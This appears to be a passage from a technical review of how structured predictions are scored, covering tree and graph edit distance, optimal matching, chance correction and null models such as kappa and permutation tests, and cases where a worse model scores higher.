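Scores with the same name can be computed differently. Zhong and colleagues called their measure TEDS, for tree-edit-distance-based similarity, and divided the edit distance by the size of the larger tree. *Hierarchical Modeling Approach to Fast and Accurate Table Recognition* (2025) still defines it that way. Khaitan and Tiwari also report a TEDS score, but they divide by the combined size of both trees, which raises the score. They also count any change to a cell's text as one full edit, which lowers it, whereas Zhong and colleagues count only the proportion of the text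 that differs. *PubTables-v2* (2025) describes another version that ignores the text. To compare scores from different papers, readers need to know the denominator, how much each edit counts and what the nodes contain.

### Graphs and optimal matching

Some records form a network, or *graph*, rather than a tree. If employees mentor one another, for example, one person can have several mentors and the links can run in a circle. The *graph edit distance* is the smallest total weight of the insertions, deletions and relabellings of nodes and links needed to turn one graph into the other.

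To find that minimum, a program must match the nodes of one graph to the nodes of the other. Two graphs of ten nodes have about 3.6 million one-to-one pairings, and two of twenty nodes have about 2.4 billion billion. Good algorithms rule out most of these without checking them, but the problem is *NP-hard*, so no known method is fast on every large case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *A Separator-based Algorithm for the Graph Edit Distance Problem* (2026) reports that the best exact methods can handle graphs of around 50 nodes in reasonable time.

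*On the Complexity of Graph Edit Distance in Restricted Graph Classes* (2026) proves that graph edit distance remains hard to compute even if both graphs are simple chains with labels. Edit distance between sequences is easy to compute because an alignment has to keep the order, whereas graph edits can cut a chain into pieces and join them in another order.

Many programs use *optimal matching*, which pairs predicted items with reference items so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Suppose a model predicts two items, X and Y, and the reference contains A and B. X has a similarity of 0.9 to A and 0.8 to B, while Y has a similarity of 0.8 to A and 0.1 to B. Pairing the closest items first would match X with A and leave Y with B, for a total of 1.0. Matching X with B and Y with A gives 1.6. The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the best total without trying every combination, and its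 running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of items. *PubTables-v2* describes the same kind of matching for documents with several tables, where it is not obvious which predicted table corresponds to which real one.

For graphs, the program first estimates how much editing it would take to turn each node of one graph into each node of the other. It finds the pairing that needs the least editing by these estimates, then adds up all the node and link edits that this pairing requires. *Approximating the Graph Edit Distance with Compact Neighborhood Representations* (2023) explains that this total is an upper bound, so the true distance may be smaller.

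The estimated distance can be much larger than the true one. Suppose four people, all labelled "engineer", form a line in which 1 works with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 4. The prediction contains the same line but numbers the people differently, so that it runs 2, 4, 1, 3. The true distance is 0 because the numbers are arbitrary. If the program compares people only by label, every pairing looks equally good, and it may pair people who happen to have the same number. None of the three links then agree, which makes six edits. If the program also compares how many links each person has, it will match the ends of one line to the ends of the other. But it can still swap the two people in the middle, which leaves four edits.

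*An interdisciplinary survey of network similarity methods* (2019) also notes that including the cost of links improves the estimate but doesn't guarantee the right answer. A similarity score based on such an estimate can therefore be too low, even for a perfect prediction. *Comparing heuristics for graph edit distance computation* (Blumenthal, Boria and colleagues, 2019) reviews methods that give upper or lower bounds. Using one of each would show how far off the estimate could be.

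None of this is necessary if the nodes have fixed identities. In the graph tasks of He and colleagues, the prediction and the reference have the same nodes, so only the links need to be compared. He and colleagues divide the number of links that appear in only one graph by the sum of the two graphs' link counts, and subtract the result from 1. With p predicted links, r reference links and c in common, this gives 1 − (p + r − 2c)/(p + r) = 2c/(p + r). This is the F1 score over links, although they present it as a form of edit distance.

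### Object Aligner

Drchal's program Object Aligner combines several of these methods in a score for whole records. Its inputs are the reference, the prediction and a *schema*, a description of the fields the record should contain. In the schema, the user chooses how to compare each kind of value, how much each field counts and whether the order of each list matters. The program first pairs parts of the prediction with parts of the reference, then scores the individual values and combines these scores level by level.

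Drchal's main example is an organisation's record with six people, three mentorships, a three-item agenda and a period given as a start year and an end year. The prediction leaves out an intern called Eve, swaps the first two agenda items, has "closin" for "closing" and gets the end year wrong by one. It also lists the people in another order and gives them different identification numbers, but these differences are not errors.

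The program matches fields by name. For lists in which order doesn't matter, such as the people here, it matches items using the Hungarian algorithm. In ordered lists, the matches must not cross, as in a sequence alignment. The score of a list is the total similarity of its matched items divided by the total number of matched pairs, missing items and extra items. The user can choose not to count missing or extra items.

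| Part of the record | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5 / 6 | 0.833 |
| Mentorships | 3 / 3 | 1.000 |
| Agenda | (1 + 0.952) / 4 | 0.488 |
| Period | (1 + 0.5) / 2 | 0.750 |
| Whole record | average of the four | 0.768 |

The agenda scores low because matches can't cross, so only one of the two swapped items can be matched. That item gets full credit, and the other counts once as missing and once as extra. The misspelt item earns 0.952 for string similarity. If order did not matter, the agenda would score 0.984 and the whole record 0.892. The rule against crossing also explains why swapping two neighbours lowered the score more than omitting an item in Drchal's ordering task in the first section.

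Links between records need an extra step. A mentorship consists of two identification numbers, and the prediction uses different numbers from the reference. Comparing the numbers directly would give the mentorships a score of 0 and lower the total to 0.52, although they connect the right people. Object Aligner therefore ignores the numbers at first and matches the people by name and role. It then checks whether each mentorship connects the matching people.

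Two of the people are engineers called Dave, so they cannot be told apart by name and role. The program distinguishes them by their links, using a method called Weisfeiler–Leman colour refinement. It starts by giving everyone the same colour, then repeatedly recolours each person based on the colours of the people they are linked to. One Dave's mentor is Alice, who has no mentor, and the other's is Carol, whose mentor is Bob. After one round, Alice and Carol have different colours, and after the next, so do the two Daves. This is much faster than comparing the graphs exactly, but different structures can end up with the same colours.

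An advantage of this kind of score is that users can trace it to individual errors. Of the 0.232 points the example loses, the agenda accounts for 0.128, the period for 0.063 and the missing intern for 0.042. Drchal's program ranks the possible repairs by how much each would add to the score.

The total also depends heavily on the weights. The same prediction would score 0.88 if the mentorships counted five times as much as each of the other parts, and 0.63 if the agenda did.

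Optimal matching can also give partial credit for invented items. If the model had replaced Eve with an intern called Frank, the program would have matched the two and given credit for the role. Drchal mentions another tool, *Stickler*, that instead counts matches below a chosen threshold as errors.

### Separate scores for structure and content

Zhao and colleagues' system, Structure-BiEval, gives each output two separate scores. It uses fixed templates to turn an existing record or table into plain sentences, such as one stating that a node with the value 101 exists under a certain path. A language model then has to rebuild the original from these sentences, so no human needs to write a reference. The test measures how faithfully a model can reproduce a structure described to it, not whether it can predict one.

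The structure score is 1 minus the ratio of the tree edit distance to the size of the larger tree. The content score is the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of facts, each fact consisting of a path, a field name and a value. Both scores are 0 if the program cannot read the output, for example because a bracket is missing. Zhao and colleagues leave such errors unrepaired because an automated web service would reject the output too.

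A structure score and a content score can show whether a model tends to lose the arrangement or the values, but they don't fully separate the two kinds of error. For the customer record with the misplaced address, the structure score is 0.67 and the content score is only 0.20, although every value is correct. The content score includes the path, so a nesting error lowers both scores and can lower the content score more. The 0.20 therefore does not mean that the model invented most of the data.

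In tables, the path includes the row and column numbers. If a model adds an extra row at the top and copies everything else correctly, every original cell is one row too low and the content score can fall to 0. Zhao and colleagues accept that their rule penalises harmless reordering because they expect the programs that use the data to rely on fixed positions, but the penalty would make little sense for a person reading the table.

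### Embeddings and judging models

Free text raises a different problem because people can say the same thing in many ways. "American" and "from the United States" can mean the same thing but share no words. A small difference in wording can also reverse the meaning, as in "refund approved" and "refund not approved".

An *embedding* is a list of numbers, typically hundreds long, that represents a text. A trained model produces these lists so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as vectors, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their vector lengths. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Some methods, such as BERTScore, instead compare the embeddings of individual words and combine the best matches into precision, recall and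 F1.

An embedding score can recognise paraphrases that an edit distance would treat as errors. But a score of 0.96 does not mean that 96% of the content is right, and no list of edits explains the missing 0.04. Siddiqi argues that embedding scores are also poor at distinguishing entailment from contradiction. Scores that count matching parts have a similar weakness. In his example, two graphs of sentence meaning differ only in a marker for "not". If the graphs are 95% identical, the usual overlap score is still about 0.95.

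Another solution is to use rules to remove differences that don't matter. The expressions a + b and b + a are each a tree of three nodes, and ordinary tree edit distance gives them a similarity of only 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. Liu and colleagues first apply transformations that preserve the logic of a statement, using the proof-checking language Lean. If two statements are proved equivalent this way, their distance becomes 0. This works for mathematics because it has exact rules for equivalence, which everyday conversation lacks.

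A *judging model* is a language model that rates a prediction, often using the reference and a list of criteria. For example, it could rate from 1 to 5 how well a predicted reply captures what the customer wanted. It can take account of tone, context and several acceptable answers, which are hard to express as edits. But the rating depends on the wording of the instructions and the choice of model, so two studies that both report a judging model's score may have measured quite different things.

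Drchal adds that judges are expensive, can give different ratings to the same answer, and may favour longer answers or those in a certain position. Siddiqi says a judge might treat "almost all patients recovered" as equivalent to "every patient recovered". He also points out that companies update their models, so the same pair of texts may get a different rating a few months later, whereas their edit distance stays the same.

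## How high unrelated pairs score

Two unrelated sequences usually still score above 0 because they use the same few labels. How far above 0 depends on the scoring method, the number of labels, how common each label is and how long the sequences are. Listing every case gives the answer for very short sequences.

### Random sequences

Suppose a conversation has two turns, each either a question (Q) or an answer (A). There are four possible conversations (QQ, QA, AQ and AA), so there are 16 ways to pair a predicted conversation with an observed one. In four of these pairs, the conversations are identical, so their longest common subsequence is two turns long. In two pairs, QQ with AA and AA with QQ, its length is zero, and in the other ten it is one. If all 16 pairs are equally likely, the average length is (4 × 2 + 10 × 1)/16 = 1.125 turns out of 2, so a forecaster who flips a coin for every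 turn gets an average common-subsequence score of 56%.

The same forecaster does better on longer conversations:

| Turns | Position agreement | Levenshtein | Common subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Very many | 0.50 | 0.71–0.74 | about 0.81 |

Joining two pairs of random conversations end to end produces one longer pair. The longer conversations share at least the two original common subsequences, one after the other, so doubling the length can't lower the average share. New matches can also raise it, because a question near the end of the first half of one conversation can now match a question near the start of the second half of the other. The average therefore approaches its limit from below. Position agreement compares only questions at the same position, so it stays at 50%.

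The limits for common subsequences are called the *Chvátal–Sankoff constants*, after the two mathematicians who began studying them in the 1970s. There is one constant for each number of equally likely labels. By 2009, mathematicians had proved that the constant is at least 0.788 for two labels, 0.599 for four and 0.387 for ten. Heineman, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Lower Bounds on the Expected Length of Longest Common Subsequences*, raised the lower bound for two labels to 0.793 and improved nearly all the others. The best upper bound they cite for two labels is 0.826, and simulations suggest a value of about 0.81. They describe finding the exact values as still an open problem.

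A forecaster who picks every act at random from ten labels will get a common-subsequence score of at least 0.387 on very long conversations, but a position agreement of only 0.10.

The corresponding limits for Levenshtein similarity come from *Computable Bounds and Monte Carlo Estimates of the Expected Edit Distance* (Bilardi and Schimd, 2022). They simulated long random sequences and gave ranges that contain the true limit with 99.9% confidence. The table shows 1 minus their distances.

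| Equally likely labels | Position agreement | Levenshtein | Common subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71–0.74 | about 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.48–0.51 | about 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.31–0.33 | at least 0.42 |

With 32 labels, unrelated pairs still score 0.10 to 0.13 on Levenshtein similarity, but 0.03 on position agreement. The chance score for common subsequences falls especially slowly as the number of labels grows. When that number is very large, quadrupling it only halves the constant, but cuts position agreement to a quarter.

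These limits only approximate the chance level of a real score, and a six-turn conversation is too short to rely on them. Listing every possible pair soon becomes impossible, since 60 labels give about 2 × 10²¹ pairs of six-turn conversations. But a computer can estimate the chance level by averaging the scores of random pairs. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, a thousand pairs will usually give an estimate within about 0.01 of the true value.

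In real data, some labels are also more common than others. If questions make up 90% of turns in the two-label example, two random turns agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and the common-subsequence score for two-turn conversations rises from 0.56 to 0.83. In general, the chance that two random turns agree is the sum of the squared label frequencies. Four labels with frequencies of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% give 0.34, about the same as three equally common labels. Random turns can therefore agree often even in a scheme with 60 labels, if a handful of those labels cover most turns.

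### Subtracting chance

The usual correction is

corrected score = (s − s₀)/(1 − s₀),

where s is the score and s₀ is the chance level. A perfect match stays at 1, a score at the chance level becomes 0, and anything lower becomes negative. The corrected score is the share of the distance from chance to perfection that the predictions have covered. A score of 0.75 becomes 0.50 if chance is 0.50, and 0.67 if chance is 0.25.

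*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) needed this correction because its tests had different numbers of options. Ten language models each produced something with a stated property, such as an example of a concept, and were then asked whether it had that property. The chance level was 1/2 for a yes-or-no test and 1/K for a choice among K options. On one test, GPT-5 had a corrected score of −0.05 with a standard error of 0.16, so its agreement with itself was indistinguishable from guessing. The same result would sound better as raw agreement, which would be 47.5% on a yes-or-no test.

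Differences in the chance level can also look like differences in ability. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about images, first with two possible answers and then, for 192 of the items, with the original two to five. When people saw the question first and had unlimited time to look at the image, they got 73.6% right with two options and 57.8% with the original options. Chance was 50% in the first case and about 25% in the second, so the scores corrected for chance are 0.47 and 0.44, which means most of the drop came from guessing being harder.

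This calculation assumes that people who don't know an answer guess evenly among all the options. Someone who can rule out one of four options and guesses among the rest is right a third of the time without knowing the answer, and the formula counts that as partial knowledge.

### Cohen's kappa

The best-known corrected score for labels is *Cohen's kappa*. It starts from position agreement and takes the chance level from how often each side used each label. In the help-forum example, the observed conversation is Q A S Q A T and the prediction is Q A Q A A T. They agree on four of six turns, or 0.67. Questions make up 2/6 of both sequences. Answers make up 2/6 of the observed sequence and 3/6 of the predicted one. The thank-you makes up 1/6 of both, and the model never predicted a statement. The chance agreement is therefore

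(2/6 × 2/6) + (2/6 × 3/6) + (1/6 × 0) + (1/6 × 1/6) = 11/36 ≈ 0.31,

and kappa is (24/36 − 11/36)/(1 − 11/36) = 13/25 = 0.52.

If the chance level is the same for every model, the correction can't change their ranking, because it rescales every score in the same way. Kappa can change the ranking, since its chance level depends on each model's own predictions. Suppose 70% of the acts on a forum are answers and 30% are questions. A model that always predicts an answer has an agreement and a chance agreement of 0.70, so its kappa is 0. Another model predicts each act half the time and is right in 65% of cases. Its chance agreement is 0.50 and its kappa is 0.30. Kappa ranks the second model higher because its predictions give some information about which turns are questions. A company that only wants as many correct labels as possible should still prefer the first.

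Kappa also depends on how common each label is. When agreement is 0.90, kappa is 0.80 if both sides use two labels equally often, but only 0.44 if both use one of them 90% of the time. If both sides use a single label throughout, the formula divides 0 by 0. This happens easily in short conversations, which is one reason to pool turns from many conversations before calculating kappa.

The average corrected score depends on whether the correction for chance comes before or after averaging across conversations. Suppose one conversation has a score of 0.90 with a chance level of 0.80, and another has a score of 0.40 with a chance level of 0.20. Correcting each conversation first gives 0.50 and 0.25, which average to 0.375. Averaging the scores and the chance levels first, and then correcting, gives (0.65 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.30. Both procedures are defensible, so the choice between them has to be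 reported.

### Null models from weak to strict

Null models differ in how many features of real data their uninformative predictions keep. Predictions that keep more features usually score higher, so less of the language model's score can be credited to the language model.

The weakest common null model draws each label with equal probability. It keeps only the conversation's length and the set of labels. It is easy to beat because anyone who had read a few help-forum threads would know that the labels are not equally likely.

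Shuffling keeps the labels that the model predicted but puts them in random order. For position agreement, the average over all possible orders equals the chance agreement in kappa, which is 11/36 for the help-forum prediction. Shuffling also works for scores that have no formula for chance agreement. The six predicted acts have 60 different orders, and their average common-subsequence score is 0.594. Corrected for chance, the actual prediction's score of 0.83 becomes (0.833 − 0.594)/(1 − 0.594), or 0.59. The raw common-subsequence score is much higher than position agreement (0.83 against 0.67), but the corrected scores are close (0.59 against 0.52).

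But shuffling can't test a score that ignores order. The F1 score on counts is 0.83 for all 60 orders, so the corrected score is 0. This doesn't mean the model had no information about which acts would occur, because the shuffled predictions contain the same acts in the same numbers, which is all that F1 measures.

A stricter null model also keeps the transitions, meaning how often one act follows another. It is a random counterpart to trivial predictors that choose the most common next act. In the help-forum prediction, an answer follows a question twice, and a question, another answer and the thank-you each follow an answer once. Only the prediction itself and the sequence Q A A Q A T have these transitions. That sequence matches the observed conversation in five places, while the prediction matches it in four.

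| Null model | Chance level (position) | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Four labels, equally likely | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Predicted labels in random order | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Predicted transitions kept | 0.75 | −0.33 |

The last row is an extreme case, because a choice between two sequences is hardly random. In practice, a researcher would estimate the transitions from many other conversations and use them to generate new sequences. The model would then get credit only for what it predicted beyond the usual order of events.

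The strictest of these null models pairs each prediction with the real record of a different case. Suppose a model's forecasts average 0.75 against the right conversations and 0.72 against the wrong ones from the same forum. The corrected score is (0.75 − 0.72)/(1 − 0.72) = 0.11. If shuffling were used instead and gave a chance level of 0.59, the corrected score would be 0.39. In this example, most of the model's apparent skill would come from knowing how conversations on this forum usually go rather than from knowing the particular conversation.

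Goldstein and Rinott, in *A Permutation Test For Matching and its Asymptotic Distribution*, developed tests for this situation. In one of their examples, doctors first ranked diseases by how common they thought each was, then ranked the possible diagnoses for a described patient. The question was whether a doctor's personal view of how common the diseases are influences the diagnosis. A positive correlation between a doctor's two rankings wouldn't show this, because all doctors share medical knowledge and any two rankings will be somewhat alike. The test therefore compares each doctor's own pair of rankings with pairs that combine one doctor's first ranking with another's second. In another example, an instructor suspects that students copy from their neighbours. Any two exams will resemble each other, so only unusual similarity between neighbours suggests copying.

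Correcting a score by pairing forecasts with the wrong case is too strict for some purposes. If nearly every customer of a company asks the same three questions in the same order, a perfect forecast for one customer will also fit the others. A forecast that is even slightly wrong will then get a corrected score close to 0, although the company may only want to know what those questions are.

When questions have right answers, a model and a person can also agree because both know the answer. If each is right on 80% of questions with two options, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 68% of the questions (0.8² + 0.2²). Kang and colleagues therefore used a null model that keeps the accuracy of both sides. They compared SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, with people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds. Accuracy alone predicted about 430 disagreements on 960 items,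 but the model and the people disagreed on about 370, so they tended to miss the same items.

### How the choice changes conclusions

The best evidence on how much the null model matters comes from related fields that compare groupings of data or the internal workings of models, rather than predictions with records. The statistical problem is the same, but the effects may differ in size for structured predictions.

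Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, studied scores that compare two ways of dividing the same items into groups. One such score, the Rand index, is the fraction of item pairs that both groupings put together or both keep apart. With ten groups in each grouping, most pairs are apart in both, so two random groupings of many items have a Rand index of about 0.82. Researchers usually correct for this with a null model that shuffles items between groups of fixed sizes, but many grouping methods fix only the number of groups.

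Gates and Ahn grouped tissue samples from 35 studies of gene activity in cancer and compared the results with known groupings, using both the usual null model and one that fixed only the number of groups. In seven studies, the method did better than chance under the usual null model and worse than chance under the other. In three, it was the reverse. Some of the verdicts changed even though the usual corrected score was above 0.4, so a clearly positive corrected score doesn't guarantee the same verdict under a different null model.

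Gates and Ahn warn that a null model can be "too random", producing groupings nothing like those in the problem, or "not random enough", already containing the features under test. Treating dialogue acts as equally likely is an example of the first problem, and the two sequences with identical transitions are an example of the second. When one side of the comparison is a reference, they also recommend keeping it fixed and randomizing only the other side. This suits structured predictions, since the observed conversation isn't a guess.

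Once the null model is fixed, the chance level doesn't have to come from simulation. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2015) derives exact formulas for the average and variance of a family of grouping scores under shuffling. The variance also makes it possible to calculate a *standardized score*, the distance from the chance level in standard deviations. Unlike a corrected score, which measures how large the agreement is, a standardized score measures how surprising it would be by chance. With enough data, even a tiny advantage over chance can be many standard deviations above the chance level.

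The variance also matters when researchers pick the best of many candidates. Romano and colleagues generated random groupings of 100 items into two to ten groups, then selected the one that scored as most similar to a reference with four groups. Because the groupings were random, no number of groups should have been selected more often than another, but the uncorrected score favoured ten. Subtracting the chance level reduced this bias, and standardizing nearly removed it.

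### Shuffling tests

A *permutation test* measures how often shuffled data score at least as high as the real data. In the help-forum example, four of the 60 orders of the predicted acts, including the prediction itself, have a common-subsequence score of 0.83, so the p-value is 4/60, or 0.067. A score of 0.83 on one six-turn conversation is weak evidence that the model can predict the order of events, but the same average over hundreds of conversations would be strong evidence.

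Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) used such tests in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* to compare the numbers that different neural networks compute internally when they process the same material. According to the hypothesis, these representations become more alike as models grow. Gröger and colleagues showed that two common features of such studies raise the scores of larger models even when the representations are unrelated. Larger models use more numbers to represent each item, which raises the chance level of many similarity scores. They also have more layers, and researchers often compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score, which tends to rise by chance as the number of comparisons grows.

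One way to account for high scores between unrelated pairs is to shuffle which item in one model goes with which item in the other, recalculate the score, and repeat this many times. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real pairing)/(1 + the number of shuffles). The 1 counts the real pairing, so 200 shuffles can't give a p-value below about 0.005. If the study reports the highest of many scores, the same search for the highest score has to be repeated for each shuffle.

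Their corrected score puts 0 at a threshold that random data would exceed at most 5% of the time, whereas kappa puts it at the average of the shuffled scores. Anything below the threshold also becomes 0. For the help-forum prediction, the average common-subsequence score of the 60 orders is 0.59 and the threshold is 0.83. The prediction's corrected score is 0.59 if the average is the zero point and 0 if the threshold is. Readers who see only "corrected for chance" cannot tell which zero point a paper used.

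The correction changed the main conclusion when Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of language and vision models on 1,024 images with captions. Before the correction, a widely used measure of overall similarity had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For a measure of whether the models treat the same items as close neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85, which suggests that the correction doesn't remove every trend.

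Unrelated structured predictions also score higher by chance when a score takes the best of several attempts. If one random forecast has a 10% chance of an exact match, the best of five independent ones has a 41% chance. The chance level also rises with the number of acceptable references when a score uses the best fit among them, as AuditKIT's does for tool calls. The null predictions therefore have to get the same number of tries as the predictions being evaluated.

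Shuffling assumes that, without a real relationship, any pairing would have been equally likely. Gröger and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for grouped data, which need shuffles that preserve the group structure. Suppose a data set contains ten excerpts from each of 50 forum threads. Pairing a forecast with an excerpt from another thread changes the topic, the participants and the moment in the conversation. A test of whether the model can predict the next few turns of a thread should therefore shuffle only within threads.

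### A scale that uses only its top end

Sometimes nearly all the scores in a study fall within a narrow, high range, so every result looks excellent. In *Code Roulette* (2026), Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues gave four language models 62 programming tasks, altered the instructions with typing errors, synonyms or paraphrases, and compared the resulting programs with those from the original instructions. BERTScore, the embedding-based measure, averaged 98.0%, and all 26,532 values were above 91.0%.

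The two programs in each pair came from versions of the same task, so these numbers aren't a chance level. But the most heavily altered instructions had so many typing errors that nobody could read them. At that point, a score based on the edit distance between the programs' syntax trees had fallen to about 0.3, which Paleyes and colleagues take to mean fundamentally different code. In an example where they plotted both measures, the tree score varied over most of its range while BERTScore stayed between 0.96 and 1. So a BERTScore of 0.96 is probably very weak evidence that two programs are alike, and even the tree score doesn't fall to 0 for programs with little in common.

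A score with a narrow range can still be useful. In that example the two measures followed a similar overall trend, and stretching the scale would make the differences easier to see. But the new zero, which should be the score expected by chance, is hard to choose. A score of 0.98 becomes 0.78 if the zero is set at 0.91, but 0.50 if it is set at 0.96. When scores are this close to the top of the scale, a small change in the assumed chance level greatly changes the corrected score. Measuring the chance level properly would require programs written for unrelated tasks, ideally in the same programming language and of similar length. Paleyes and colleagues chose the tree score for their study, partly because BERTScore gave a weaker signal and took 20 times as long to compute.

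### Does correction only move the problem?

One could object that chance correction makes a simple score depend on a debatable choice of null model. Two research groups can apply different null models to the same predictions and get corrected scores of 0.56 and −0.33, as in the help-forum example. A group could also choose a weak null model to make its results look better.

Corrected scores from different null models are indeed not comparable, but using a raw score doesn't avoid the choice of null model. Reading a raw score of 0.67 as "two thirds of the way to perfect" implicitly uses the most lenient null model, in which an uninformed prediction scores 0. That assumption is false for almost all the scores discussed here.

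The right baseline depends on what the researchers want to claim. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested have a corrected score of 0.32 against a baseline of random answers, which supports the claim that the model has learned something about how people answer surveys. Against the same model without any personal information, the corrected score is only 0.05, which gives much less support to the claim that the twins capture what is distinctive about each person. Neither score is the single correct one, so reporting both is more informative than arguing for one.

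Researchers can also publish the individual predictions together with the records, so that anyone who doubts the null model can shuffle the data another way and recalculate the score, usually in minutes.

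## Simulations and training experiments in which a worse model scores higher

A model can score well above chance and still be worse than a model with a lower score. When several outcomes are possible, a model with the wrong probabilities can outscore one with exactly the right probabilities. This follows from simple arithmetic and also appears in simulations and training experiments.

### Two labels

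Suppose each turn in a conversation is a statement with probability 0.7 and a question with probability 0.3, whatever came before. A model that samples from these exact probabilities matches the real turn 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while one that always predicts a statement matches it 70% of the time.

If a statement's true probability is 0.7 and a model predicts it with probability q, the expected agreement is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q. This increases with q, so the model scores highest at q = 1 rather than at the true value of 0.7.

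The *log score* reverses this ranking. It is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the turn that occurred, so higher is better. With natural logarithms, the correct model averages 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.61 nats. The model that always predicts a statement gives questions a probability of 0. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so a single question makes that model's average minus infinity.

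| Probability given to a statement | Agreement when the model samples | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 (true value) | 0.58 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | minus infinity |

A stricter similarity score increases the constant model's relative advantage. Over a conversation of six such turns, the correct model matches every turn 3.8% of the time (0.58⁶), and the constant model does so 11.8% of the time (0.7⁶).

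The same problem affects every similarity score, including those based on edit distance, embeddings or judging models. The expected score of a model that samples is an average over all the predictions it might make. An average can't be higher than the highest value in it, so there is always a fixed prediction that scores at least as well as sampling from the true probabilities, and usually one that scores better.

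The best fixed prediction can be a mixture of labels rather than the most common label repeated. In a very long conversation with two equally common labels, two random sequences have a common subsequence of about 81% of their length, while a prediction of only statements scores 50%.

This problem arises when models predict what people will do. When only one answer is possible, as when a model copies a film director's nationality from a paragraph, the correct model always gives that answer, and no fixed prediction can score higher.

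### A simulation of eye movements

In *State-of-the-Art in Human Scanpath Prediction*, Kümmerer and Bethge (2021) showed that a worse model can score higher on the similarity measures that scanpath researchers had long relied on. A scanpath is the sequence of points a person looks at in an image. Researchers usually test a model by generating scanpaths from it, aligning them with human ones and measuring how close they are.

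In the simulation, an image contains four eye-catching objects. The observer usually looks at them repeatedly in a fixed order, but sometimes jumps to a random one. Kümmerer and Bethge used this rule to generate 10,000 scanpaths of eight fixations (points where the eye rests). They compared the scores of the model that generated the data with those of wrong models in which random jumps were rarer, down to one that never jumped. They used two established scores: ScanMatch, which aligns sequences, allowing gaps, and MultiMatch, which compares features such as the position of each fixation and the direction of each movement.

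When each model predicted one scanpath for each observed one, less random models scored higher. The model that never jumped scored 7–8% higher than the model that generated the data. This held for both scores and for every component of MultiMatch.

Kümmerer and Bethge wrote the rule themselves, so we know which model was correct. But the 7–8% figure is specific to their set-up, and a simulation can't show how many published rankings are wrong for this reason.

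Kümmerer and Bethge argue that comparing a model's choice with a person's makes sense only if both face the same situation, which generally stops being true after the first difference. They therefore propose scoring each step given the true history. Suppose a model predicts that an observer will look at four objects in a repeating order, A B C D A B C D, but the observer skips C once and looks at A B D A B C D A. Only the first two of the eight positions match, so the position-by-position score is 0.25. Levenshtein similarity is higher, at 0.75. If the model is instead told at each step where the observer has looked so far, it predicts six of the seven moves correctly and misses only the skip.

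As well as using the true history, the score has to use the probability that the model gave to the real next step. If the model instead named one next object and got a point for each correct answer, always naming the most likely object would still score higher than sampling. Multiplying the probabilities of the real steps gives the probability of the whole sequence, so the log scores of the steps add up to the log score of the sequence. On average, a wrong model's log score is lower than the correct model's by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. A wrong model can still score higher by luck on a small sample, but not in the long run.

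On a set of 1,003 photographs, the published model DeepGaze II, which does not use where the viewer has already looked, scored 1.87 bits per fixation above a uniform guess. (A bit is 0.69 nats.) LeMeur16, which adds rules about how the eye moves from one point to the next to DeepGaze II's predictions, scored only 0.60 bits. DeepGaze III, which also uses the viewer's earlier fixations, scored 2.26 bits. Earlier fixations evidently contain useful information, but a plausible rule for using them can make predictions worse.

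### Taking the best of several predictions

Researchers often let a model make several predictions and count only the one closest to the record. A model that always predicts the same thing gains nothing from the extra attempts, and in the eye-movement simulation this method reduced the lead of the less random models. But some wrong model still beat the correct one for every number of attempts that Kümmerer and Bethge tried. They also point out that with eight attempts, a model could produce completely unrealistic scanpaths half the time with hardly any penalty.

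The two-label example shows what goes wrong. The table gives the probability that at least one of a model's attempts matches the real turn.

| Attempts | Always "statement" | Correct model | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.992 | 0.999 |

A model that is too predictable outscores the correct model when each gets one attempt, and a model that is too random outscores it when each gets five or more. The correct model will usually produce a statement within a few attempts, so with five or more it would score higher by producing questions more often.

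With two labels and two attempts, no strategy beats predicting the true probabilities, but this is a coincidence. If three labels have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the best strategy with two attempts is to predict the first label 67% of the time, the second 33% of the time, and the third never.

Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, studied the same practice in forecasts of how cars and pedestrians will move. They prove that with many attempts, the best-scoring model is approximately the square root of the true distribution, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, rather than the true distribution itself. For a bell curve, its spread is about 41% too wide. They checked the result by drawing 50,000 points from a bell curve and scoring sharpened and flattened versions of it with 256 attempts each, and the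 square root scored best.

They warn that this makes comparisons unfair when one model was trained on the best-of-several score and the others were not. Reporting the best of five predicted conversations has the same problem, and reporting the best of twenty would further favor models that are too random.

### The likeliest continuation and a sampled one

In tests on real business-process records, a forecaster predicts the remaining steps of a case, such as a loan application or a hospital stay. A neural network estimates the probability of each possible next step, and the forecaster either always takes the most likely step or draws one at random according to these probabilities. The chosen step is then added to the history for the next prediction.

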